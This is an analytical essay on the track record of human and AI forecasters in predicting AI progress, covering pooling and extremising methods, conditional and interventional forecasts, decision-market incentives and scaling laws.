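In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters the same questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 participants and 172 questions on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the first 38 questions to come due. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of four AI questions.

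| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did worse than the specialists on every question, with an average log score of −2.60 against −1.55. But all four results came from the same general improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

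The specialists had no such advantage across all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. On some climate questions the specialists did worse than superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the price was $7.50. Specialists also predicted almost twice as much direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air as superforecasters did, and both predictions were more than thirty times too high.

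Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple baselines, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This partly reflects the questions, many of which concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public.

Superforecasters earned their reputation on shorter-term questions. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. The tournament's AI questions concerned outcomes two or three years away, in a field where past frequencies were a poor guide.

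The institute now collects forecasts every month through a panel called LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Their median forecast is that by 2030 AI will use 7 percent of US electricity, assist with 18 percent of US working hours and provide daily companionship for 15 percent of adults. The institute also surveys superforecasters and the public. According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than the experts on 71 percent of forecasts, while the median expert expected much less progress than the heads of leading AI companies did.

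Even a careful panel's wording can mislead readers. On one LEAP question, panellists predicted how other people would judge the outcome, but the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported their answers as probabilities of the outcome itself. It corrected the report after readers objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's forecasts, made in spring 2026, of METR's time horizon at 80 percent reliability.

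| Group | Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | Median date for eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Reaching 3.4 hours by the end of the year would require doubling about every seven months, which was METR's long-run trend but not its recent one. Doubling every 3.6 months would bring it to about 7.5 hours. The experts' date for eight hours implies that progress will then slow sharply, since even doubling every seven months would take the horizon from 3.4 hours to eight by autumn 2027.

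These forecasts were out of date almost immediately. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that a model had already reached three hours in April. METR published a new result on 8 May, while the institute was still collecting answers.

### The first Millennium Prize problem

In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, each of which carries a $1 million reward. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems, and hardly anyone had expected this so soon.

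Todd reports that researchers in the December 2024 survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind, about 28 years too late. LEAP's experts, who were asked later, did only slightly better. Their median probabilities were 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040, even though their question also counted AI that only gave substantial help. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, gave 7 percent by December 2027.

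The LEAP experts disagreed widely. A quarter gave at least an even chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10 percent or less. This result alone can't show that the median expert was badly calibrated, but the same people also underestimated AI on mathematical tests. Todd predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, would be 32 percent at the end of 2026. It was 94 percent by September.

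Todd had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Many sceptics assumed the same, which was reasonable until the summer of 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the breakthrough. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

### People who follow AI closely

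The survey for 2025 that the blog Planned Obsolescence described had a very different sample. Epoch AI found that respondents were mostly junior and that half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. This group was probably more likely than any other to expect too much of AI.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
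| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exact, but most respondents answered after OpenAI's o3 had raised the best score to 24 percent. The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Some respondents hadn't extended the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

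The revenue forecasts were too low because the survey gave a starting figure that was several months old, and respondents typically multiplied it by two or three. Tripling the correct figure for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, still gives only $19 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes Planned Obsolescence, came third in the survey. She made similar errors, expecting slightly too much on most benchmarks and predicting revenue of $17 billion. For 2026 she chose five tasks that she thought AI had an 80 percent chance of managing by December and five harder ones that she gave 20 percent. Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports that by mid-August AI had done about three of the first five: finishing a Pokémon game, making a simple visual novel and solving the hardest problem at the year's Mathematical Olympiad. It had perhaps done one of the harder five, research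 good enough for a top mathematics journal, although it might not have been able to write the paper.

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these tasks 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted. The count is less concerning for her calibration, since she expected four and one by the end of December. Her January median forecast for METR's 50 percent time horizon, 24 hours by the end of the year, may also turn out to be close. By early March she thought it was clearly too low. METR's November figure was up to 27 hours, though on a new set of tasks.

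Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, has the best-known personal forecasting record. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story. Collier (2026) went through it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He predicted training runs costing more than $100 million, American restrictions on chips for China (which came two years earlier than he predicted), and a shift in 2025 from larger models to models that work for longer before answering. He also expected useful AI assistants in 2026.

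He reached his forecast by asking what the obvious next step would be at each stage. A model that predicts text well can become a chatbot. A chatbot can write notes to itself while it works on a problem, and then several copies can divide the work and check each other. He says he was somewhat lucky with the exact years.

His mistakes were mostly about politics and industry. He expected AI propaganda to become far more powerful and to help split the internet into separate systems for liberals and conservatives. He also expected new chip factories to relieve the chip shortage in 2024, but most were late and the shortage got worse. The essay is hard to score overall because he attached no probabilities and judged many of the results himself.

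In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Of the five results Todd forecast for the panel, three fell within his ranges, and progress on the other two was much faster than he had allowed for.

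Todd's main error was hedging between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one after it. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic. Todd says a reader would have done well to assume that anything they promised within six months would take six to eighteen months. But leaders mostly speak in interviews and essays, where they choose the subject and seldom give probabilities, so their record isn't comparable with that of a panel answering fixed questions. They also have products to sell and, unlike the panel, have seen unreleased models.

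### Combining forecasts

A group's forecast depends on how someone combines its members' answers. The mean and the median are the simplest methods. Another is the geometric mean of odds. A probability $p$ corresponds to odds of $p/(1-p)$, so 20 percent is odds of 0.25. For $n$ forecasters, the pooled probability $p$ satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n},$$

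which amounts to averaging their log-odds. Suppose three people give a milestone 1, 10 and 50 percent. Their odds are 1/99, 1/9 and 1. The product is 1/891 and its cube root is about 0.104, or a probability of 9.4 percent. Now suppose the most sceptical of the three says 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 50% | 20.3% | 10% | 9.4% |
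| 0.1%, 10%, 50% | 20.0% | 10% | 4.6% |

The change hardly affects the mean, doesn't change the median and halves the geometric mean. The geometric mean is therefore useful when people choose small probabilities carefully. It works badly when someone types 0.1 percent to mean "no", and a single forecast of zero makes the pooled forecast zero. One advantage is that if new evidence doubles each person's odds, the pooled odds double too, so the group gets the same answer whether it pools before or after updating.

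AI Impacts gets its dates by averaging respondents' probability curves. In its reanalysis of the 2023 survey, using the median instead greatly changed the combined forecast, but AI Impacts reports very low confidence that this is an improvement. A survey date can therefore depend on how the responses are combined as well as how the questions are worded.

Pooling forecasts usually improves accuracy because individual errors partly cancel. The Forecasting Research Institute found that in the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical participant's. The median forecasts may have beaten the "no change" baseline, but they didn't beat trend extrapolation.

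Some forecasters then "extremise" the result, moving it away from 50 percent, because people with different evidence would be more confident if they could share it. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5, for example, turns 80 percent into 89 percent. Extremising makes the forecast worse when everybody is wrong in the same direction. The same multiplier would have lowered the superforecasters' average for the AI results from 9.7 percent to 3.4 percent.

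### AI systems as forecasters

Metaculus runs regular tournaments between AI forecasting systems, known as bots, and a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the head-to-head score of the top ten bots in each tournament. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the humans did better.

| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
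|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Anyone extending this series in mid-2025 would have predicted that the bots would fall further behind. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could pass its professionals by mid-2027. By summer 2026 the gap between them was already smaller than chance alone would usually produce, though that doesn't prove they are equally good. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring.

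Bots also came first, second and fifth in the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Winning one contest with hundreds of entrants takes luck as well as ability. The Forecasting Research Institute provided stronger evidence in July, when it found that AI had drawn level with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a large and regularly updated set of questions. That finding helped change the mind of Robert de Neufville, who now works with a company that builds bots, as he writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). A year earlier, he had written that language models could not compete with the best humans.

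*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system. Several copies of a language model search the news separately, and each gives a probability. A simple average of these probabilities is hard to beat. Accuracy fell when another model read all the forecasts and chose a final number, because that model gave too much weight to outliers. Having it look up the facts on which the copies disagreed worked better. The last step is to extremise the forecast, which means moving it further from 50 percent, because language models hedge and may say 60 percent when the evidence supports 85.

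The system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but did slightly worse than market prices on 1,610 questions from a prediction market. Combining its forecasts with the prices gave better results than the prices alone, so the forecasts must have contained information that the prices did not reflect.

Adding more bots to a team can make its forecasts worse. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the best ten. Averaging forecasts can reduce random errors, but it doesn't remove errors that many weak bots share.

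These results are weak evidence that AI systems can predict when AI will reach a distant milestone. The tournament questions cover many subjects and usually have answers within months. Superforecasters are very good at such questions but did badly at forecasting AI progress. An AI system that has only matched them may have the same weakness.

### Skill, or a lean towards fast progress

In Todd's ranking, the groups that expected AI to improve faster generally placed higher. Had progress stalled in 2025, superforecasters and the public would probably have ranked highest. The groups that did well may have understood AI better, or they may have tended to predict fast progress in a period when progress happened to be fast.

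The climate questions suggest that AI specialists forecast AI better than superforecasters partly because they expected faster progress. In the 2022 tournament, specialists expected faster technological progress than superforecasters did on both AI and green technology. They were more accurate than superforecasters on AI but less accurate on green technology. The specialists in the two fields were different people, but if specialists are generally optimistic about their own subject, that would produce this pattern without any extra skill.

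In the 2025 survey, AI beat expectations on Cybench but fell short of them on SWE-bench Verified, so a forecaster who raised every number would have done better on the first and worse on the second. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts but scored about the same as everyone else. The respondents already followed AI closely, so this result may not hold for other people.

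Forecasts of fast progress may owe much of their success to extending trends. Todd attributes his later improvement partly to this. By the end of 2025 he had stopped assuming a return to the slower trend, and he no longer judged gains on tests by percentage points. Both changes improve the method, but anyone can copy them, and they do little to help predict when the trend will break.

Kokotajlo's essay is better evidence of skill. A general lean towards fast progress could have led him to predict powerful AI by 2026, but not the order in which chatbots, step-by-step reasoning and agents would appear. The essay became famous because its forecasts turned out well, so luck must account for some of its success. Still, he and his colleagues did well again in the 2025 survey, which they entered before anyone knew the answers.

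Superforecasters may be adjusting their forecasts, since in spring 2026 they expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks two years earlier than the experts did. They have been more sceptical than the experts that AI will speed up its own development, which is the more important question. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 percent among AI forecasting experts and 8 percent among superforecasters. Estimates rose to 18 percent for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

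The experts' better record on AI benchmarks is a reason to prefer their estimate of 20 percent to the estimate of 8 percent, but not a strong one. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. People with equally good records disagreed about what would happen later in the century, so choosing the most accurate forecasters would not settle the disagreement.

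### Growth, jobs and adoption

The commentator Richard Hanania accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, and asks why the growth and job losses haven't followed. Todd agrees that AI has had no large effects on GDP or employment so far.

This counts against some forecasters who expected fast progress more than others. In March 2025 Todd wrote that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while, and Kokotajlo wrote in a 2021 essay that AI would not yet be raising GDP growth in 2026. Both expected capability to come well before economic effects. Some respondents to the 2025 survey expected AI to disrupt the job market sooner, which was partly why they predicted that more than 5 percent of Americans would name technology as the country's biggest problem. The actual figure was about 0.6 percent.

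Forecasts of adoption have been too low in some cases and too high in others. Kokotajlo predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and more than a billion now use AI. Most LEAP forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7 percent. Progress was slower than the fast forecasts where it depended on construction or on dealing with other people. The chip factories were late, and in August Planned Obsolescence still reported no known case of an AI organising a wedding from start to finish. Cotra attributes this to poor reliability and judgement.

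AI revenue can grow quickly without much effect on GDP. The $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July is about a third of one percent of the US economy, and some of it comes from customers abroad. AI could raise output by much more than companies pay for it, but the revenue forecasts don't measure that.

Economists now take the possibility of larger economic effects from AI more seriously. In *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, Chivers (2026) reports that surveyed economists, technology workers and professional forecasters expect large advances in AI capability by 2030. They think GDP growth could reach levels not seen since the Second World War, with a smaller share of people in the labour force, but only if AI develops at the fastest pace they consider.

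## Predicting an outcome and knowing how to change it

A forecaster can know when an AI milestone will arrive and have no idea how to change the date. For foresight to give control, as Comte's maxim promises, five things must be true:

1. The forecaster knows what is coming.
2. Some action would change it.
3. The forecaster knows which actions would work and which would not.
4. Someone able to take an action that works is willing to take it.
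5. There is still time.

If all five premises are true, someone can use the forecast to change the outcome. But a forecast alone establishes only the first, and small doubts about the rest add up. Someone who is 80 percent sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should be only 33 percent sure that all five are true.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a report from the foreign-policy think tank fp21, gives the example of the US government being caught off guard in 2021 by how quickly the Afghan government collapsed. The United States knew how to evacuate people and could have done so sooner, since it was managing its own withdrawal, but it did not know how soon it would need to.

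An eclipse fails only the second premise, because astronomers know that no available action would affect it. Knowing what causes an outcome doesn't necessarily let anyone change it. *Causation and Manipulability*, an article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that the moon's pull causes the tides, but nobody can alter that pull. Technological determinists think nobody can change the arrival of AI either.

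Naval commanders in the early eighteenth century expected scurvy on long voyages but did not know how to prevent it. They had good reason to try and months to prepare, and citrus fruit would have worked. But they didn't know which of the many supposed remedies was effective, and the British navy tried vinegar and dilute sulphuric acid.

In early 2022 the US government correctly predicted that Russia would invade Ukraine. An order from Moscow would have stopped the invasion, but the people who could give that order did not want to. fp21 still counts the forecast as a success, since foresight can help people prepare for something they cannot prevent.

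Sometimes people foresee an outcome and know how to prevent it, but don't have enough time. When the lookouts on the *Titanic* saw the iceberg, the officer in charge knew the ship had to turn and gave the order at once. The ship struck the ice within about a minute, but the same order given a little earlier would have saved it.

### Whether a correct forecast leaves anything to change

The first two premises can seem to contradict each other. If a forecaster knows that a milestone will arrive in 2028, then it will, and it seems to follow that nobody can prevent it.

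The error in this reasoning is to assume that if something will not happen, it cannot happen. Suppose a doctor knows that a patient will refuse a treatment that would have worked, and correctly predicts that the patient will die. The doctor predicts this only because they expect the refusal. In the same way, someone can correctly forecast that a milestone will arrive in 2028 because they know that nobody will act to stop it.

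A harder problem arises when people choose what to do based on the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example about Covid-19. Suppose a large outbreak is certain without social distancing, distancing always prevents it, and the government imposes distancing only if a forecaster puts the chance of an outbreak above 50 percent. Every possible forecast is then wrong, because a forecast above 50 percent leads to no outbreak and a forecast of 50 percent or less leads to one.

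The forecaster can avoid this problem by forecasting a 100 percent chance of an outbreak without distancing and a zero percent chance with it. Both forecasts are correct whatever the government decides, and together they show that distancing would prevent the outbreak. These are conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if some other event happens.

This solution fails if the forecast can affect the outcome other than through the event it is conditional on. For example, if the forecast frightens people into staying at home without being told to, the chance of an outbreak "without distancing rules" still depends on what the forecaster announced.

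### Observing and intervening

Conditional forecasts can mislead a decision-maker, because "if there is a pause" can mean either "if we learn that a pause has happened" or "if we impose one".

A barometer helps predict storms but gives no control over them, because low air pressure both lowers the reading and brings storms. Suppose the reading is low on 20 percent of days, and a storm follows 60 percent of low readings and 5 percent of the rest. Storms then follow 16 percent of all days. Someone who sees a low reading should put the chance of a storm at 60 percent. Someone who pushes the needle down by hand should still put it at 16 percent, because moving the needle doesn't change the air pressure.

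The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, writes the first probability as $P(y \mid x)$, the chance of $y$ given that we observe $x$. He writes the second as $P(y \mid do(x))$, the chance of $y$ given that we intervene to set $x$. Here

$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{low reading}) = 0.60, \qquad P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{low reading})) = 0.16.$$

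Pearl stresses that passive observation alone cannot reveal the effect of an intervention, however much data there is. A shop, for example, cannot tell from its sales records what would happen if it doubled its prices, because it may have raised prices in the past in response to high demand.

To test whether one thing causes another, an intervention has to be independent of the outcome's other causes. Suppose an experimenter checks the air pressure and then sets a barometer's needle to match. The experimenter acts freely, but low readings still precede storms, so the needle still seems to cause them. *Causation and Manipulability* suggests using a randomising device to set the needle instead. Governments face the same difficulty if they pause AI development when progress alarms them, because the pause then depends on progress that may itself affect the outcome.

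### A pause that works and looks useless

Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that a pause is more likely if it is fast. A pause makes a certain milestone less likely to arrive by 2028 in either case. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pause | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of the milestone without a pause | 90% | 30% |
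| Chance of the milestone with a pause | 60% | 10% |

It is easier to see what follows by imagining 1,000 possible histories that match these probabilities.

| | Histories | Milestone arrives by 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, pause | 250 | 150 |
| Fast progress, no pause | 250 | 225 |
| Slow progress, pause | 50 | 5 |
| Slow progress, no pause | 450 | 135 |

The milestone arrives in 155 of the 300 histories with a pause (52 percent) and in 360 of the 700 without one (51 percent). A perfectly accurate forecaster would give these percentages as the conditional probabilities of the milestone, and an official who compared them would conclude that pausing achieves nothing.

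Imposing a pause would make the milestone much less likely. If a government paused regardless of the pace of progress, half of the histories would have fast progress and half slow, so the chance of the milestone would be the average of 60 and 10 percent, which is 35 percent. If the government ruled out a pause, the chance would be the average of 90 and 30 percent, which is 60 percent.

The conditional forecasts hide this effect because a pause is also a sign of fast progress. Progress is fast in 83 percent of the histories with a pause but in only 36 percent of those without. Writing $x$ for the decision about a pause, $y$ for the milestone and $z$ for the pace of progress, the two calculations are

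$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_z P(y\mid x,z)\,P(z\mid x), \qquad P(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid x,z)\,P(z).$$

The two formulas differ only in the last term. The ordinary conditional forecast weights each pace by how likely it is once we know whether there was a pause. The second formula, which Pearl uses for cases like this one, weights each pace by how likely it is before we know that.

The error would be larger if governments paused in 80 percent of the histories with fast progress instead of 50 percent. The conditional forecasts would then be 54 percent with a pause and 41 percent without, so the pause would seem to speed up the milestone, although its real effect would be unchanged.

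Real forecasting markets have this problem too. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) discusses a market on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year. Its prices implied an 18 percent chance if NATO declared a no-fly zone over any part of Ukraine and 5.4 percent if it did not. Dynomight thinks the difference is probably because a no-fly zone would escalate the war. But the same prices could arise if a no-fly zone had no effect itself and only revealed that NATO's leaders were aggressive enough to take other dangerous steps.

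Because the decision to pause came before the milestone, the milestone can't have caused the pause, but fast progress could still have caused both.

It is better to ask for separate forecasts for fast and slow progress, which gives the four probabilities in the first table. The official can then see that a pause reduces the chance of the milestone by 30 percentage points if progress is fast and 20 if it is slow. This works only if nothing besides the pace of progress influences both the pause and the milestone. A war, for instance, might make a pause less likely and also speed up military AI. Pearl shows that in a case like this, no data on the three variables can confirm or refute the assumption that no such factor exists. People have to defend it using what they know about governments and AI development.

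Even afterwards, it would be hard to tell whether the pause had worked. Suppose a government pauses and the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2028. Pearl treats questions like whether it would have arrived without the pause as a separate and harder kind, which even experiments generally cannot answer. Someone who knew every number in the tables could say only that the probability that it would have arrived was between 59 and 79 percent, because the tables give the chance of the milestone with a pause and without one, but not how often the same history would have had the same result either way.

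### Forecasts for the branch nobody took

If the government decides against a pause, forecasters can eventually score the forecast of what happens without a pause, but never the forecast of what would have happened with one. Boeken and colleagues therefore distinguish between conditional forecasts that are correct about the actions people might actually take, which is all that ordinary scoring can check, and those that are also correct about actions people will certainly not take.

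Forecasters whose predictions influence policy can have a reason to lie, even under a proper scoring rule. Suppose a forecaster thinks an AI milestone is 50 percent likely without a government pause and 5 percent likely with one. Their expected Brier score is 0.25 without a pause and about 0.05 with one. Lower scores are better, so they would prefer a pause. They can make a pause more likely by announcing that the milestone is 95 percent likely without it. If the government then pauses, nobody can score that exaggerated forecast, because it applied only if there was no pause.

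In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues give an example in which lying leads to a worse decision. A manager will hire whichever of two developers seems more likely to finish a project on time. The current forecasts are 60 percent for A and 80 percent for B. An expert knows that A's true chance is 70 percent and that the forecast for B is right. The manager pays experts for improving the forecast for whichever developer is hired.

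An honest expert would raise A's forecast to 70 percent and earn nothing, because the manager would hire B. A dishonest expert would also lower B's forecast to, say, 69 percent. The manager would then hire A, reward the expert for the improved forecast, and never find out that the expert had lied about B.

Chen and colleagues solve this by making the decision partly random. If the manager chooses action $a$ with probability $d_a$, and $s_a$ is the ordinary score for the forecast about that action, the expert receives $s_a/d_a$. The expected payment is

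$$\sum_a d_a\,\frac{s_a}{d_a}=\sum_a s_a,$$

so the probabilities cancel, and the expert gains nothing by changing which action the manager is likely to take.

Suppose the manager hires the developer with the better forecast 95 percent of the time and the other 5 percent of the time. The table shows the expert's expected earnings, measured as the improvement in Brier score.

| | Manager always follows the forecasts | Manager follows them 95% of the time, with adjusted payments |
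|---|---|---|
| Expert is honest | 0 | 0.010 |
| Expert lies about B | 0.010 | −0.002 |

Under the random rule the manager occasionally hires B after the lie, and the expert then pays a penalty 20 times the usual size.

For a payment rule to make honesty each expert's single best choice, every action must have some chance of being chosen. Suppose two experts disagree only about what a pause would do, and the government will certainly not pause. Any given report would earn both experts the same amount on average, so no payment rule can make honesty the single best choice for each of them. Giving a pause a tiny chance creates another problem. If the chance is one in a thousand, the government must multiply any payment for the pause forecast by 1,000, and its possible losses grow without limit as the chance approaches zero.

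### What randomised decisions would add

Randomising also removes the other problem with conditional forecasts. If a government tossed a coin to decide on a pause, fast progress would no longer make a pause more likely. Of the 1,000 histories, 500 would have a pause, and half of those would have fast progress. The milestone would arrive in 175 of the 500 histories with a pause, or 35 percent, and in 300 of the 500 without one, or 60 percent. The ordinary conditional forecasts would then equal the probabilities that result from intervening.

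The obvious drawback of randomising is that a decision-maker must sometimes take the action that looks worse. Dynomight proposes a compromise in which the decision-maker rolls a 20-sided die. On any result from 1 to 19, they cancel all the bets and do whatever seems best, which may include following the market. On a 20, the bets count and they toss a coin to decide. A government might accept this for minor choices but would be unlikely to accept it for a pause in AI development, and Dynomight hopes that NATO will not randomise its decision about a no-fly zone.

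A single random decision could make forecasters more honest, but it would show little about the effects of a pause. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 60 and 35 percent, researchers would need about 120 independent decisions, half of them pauses. The world will get at most a few chances to pause frontier AI, and they will not be independent. Randomisation is better suited to smaller decisions that recur, such as which models an overloaded regulator inspects first.

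An easier substitute, which Dynomight credits to the economist Robin Hanson, is to count only bets on decisions that were nearly tied, since chance largely settles those. For example, a forecast of what a pause would do might count only if a legislature passed or rejected the pause by a vote or two. But a narrowly passed pause may be weaker than one with broad support, so the forecast might not apply to the latter.

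*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring experts on how well they predict a proxy, something everyone can observe whichever action the decision-maker takes. The decision-maker can then always choose the best-looking option, but the forecasts are only as useful as the proxy. Chen, Ruberry and Shnayder analyse a third possibility, asking one expert to recommend an action instead of predicting the effects of all of them. If the expert's pay depends on how well things turn out, they have a reason to recommend the best action. But the decision-maker then has to trust one person's judgement, which is a poor basis for decisions about AI because experts disagree so much about it.

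### Scaling laws: foresight that developers can use

The strongest case for foresight as control comes from inside AI companies. Developers train language models to predict the next piece of a text, and "loss" measures how badly a model does this. Loss falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power, and they call the regularity a scaling law. A common form is

$$L(C)=aC^{b}+c,$$

where $C$ is the computing power used in training, $b$ is negative, and $c$ is the part of the loss that no amount of computing power removes. A developer trains several small models, estimates $a$, $b$ and $c$ from them, and calculates the loss of a much larger one.

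The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code. OpenAI based the prediction on models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and made it shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any results from that run.

This kind of forecast satisfies the five premises unusually well. The developer sets the computing power for each small model, so it can estimate $P(\text{loss} \mid do(\text{compute}))$ directly from interventions rather than from correlations. It also owns the computers and can change its plans before it spends most of the money.

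Even when developers know how to lower the loss, doing so can take far more computing power. If $b$ were −0.05, using 10,000 times as much would reduce the removable part of the loss by 37 percent, and halving that part would take about a million times as much. Knowing this in advance gives developers a form of control, because they can decide whether the improvement is worth the cost.

People care much more about what a model can do than about its loss, but specific abilities are harder to predict. OpenAI had some success predicting how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest.

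OpenAI had to leave out the hardest problems because small models almost never solve them. If a small model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a developer who runs it 100 times has a 99 percent chance of seeing no successes at all. The developer can't distinguish that result from one for a problem the model could never solve, and has no trend to extrapolate.

Abilities can also improve much more suddenly than the loss does. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right. If it is 90 percent reliable on each step, it completes the task 12 percent of the time, and at 99 percent reliability this rises to 82 percent. A forecaster who sees steady progress on the individual steps may be surprised by the jump in completed tasks.

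Sometimes the trend reverses. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, which OpenAI included in its GPT-4 report, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 did much better than any of them. Someone who had extended the earlier trend would have predicted a decline. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict and said it planned to register forecasts of various abilities before future large training runs.

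Later in 2023, *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* likewise concluded that a predictable loss does not guarantee predictable performance on particular tasks. Researchers were still working on the problem in 2025, when *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* examined scaling laws for tests in which a model has to write out its answer.

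A new training method can also make an old scaling law less useful. Forecasters could not have used a law relating loss to computing power under earlier methods to predict how much faster Epoch AI's capabilities index would rise once companies released reasoning models.

Scaling laws therefore give a developer good control over one property of its next model, the loss. They are much less help to a developer who wants to stop short of a dangerous ability, because the developer cannot tell from the loss when that ability will appear. They also give a government no direct way to influence what several competing companies build.

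### Why officials underuse forecasts

Officials usually know much less than this about what their actions would do. Sarma and colleagues conclude that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because forecasts do not show how decisions affect outcomes. They recommend asking conditional questions, such as how the expected dates would change under different investment or diplomatic policies. They expect senior officials will have to organise this, because agencies seldom build forecasts into their planning on their own.

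This diagnosis is plausible, but Sarma and colleagues state it as part of a recommendation and offer no data there on how officials use forecasts. An official who followed their advice by asking for the chance of a milestone with and without a pause could be told 52 percent with one and 51 percent without, and reject a policy that would lower the chance from 60 to 35 percent. To avoid this, the official has to specify that the government would impose the pause however fast progress was, or ask about each pace of progress separately.

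Better questions may not be enough to make forecasts influence policy. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* questions the common assumption that policymakers will use accurate forecasts once they are published. Sarma and colleagues note that AI systems have passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests meant to last for years, yet no single achievement changed policy dramatically. They think this is partly because people disputed what each achievement meant. Officials already knew about these achievements, so more accurate forecasts of their dates would probably have made little difference.

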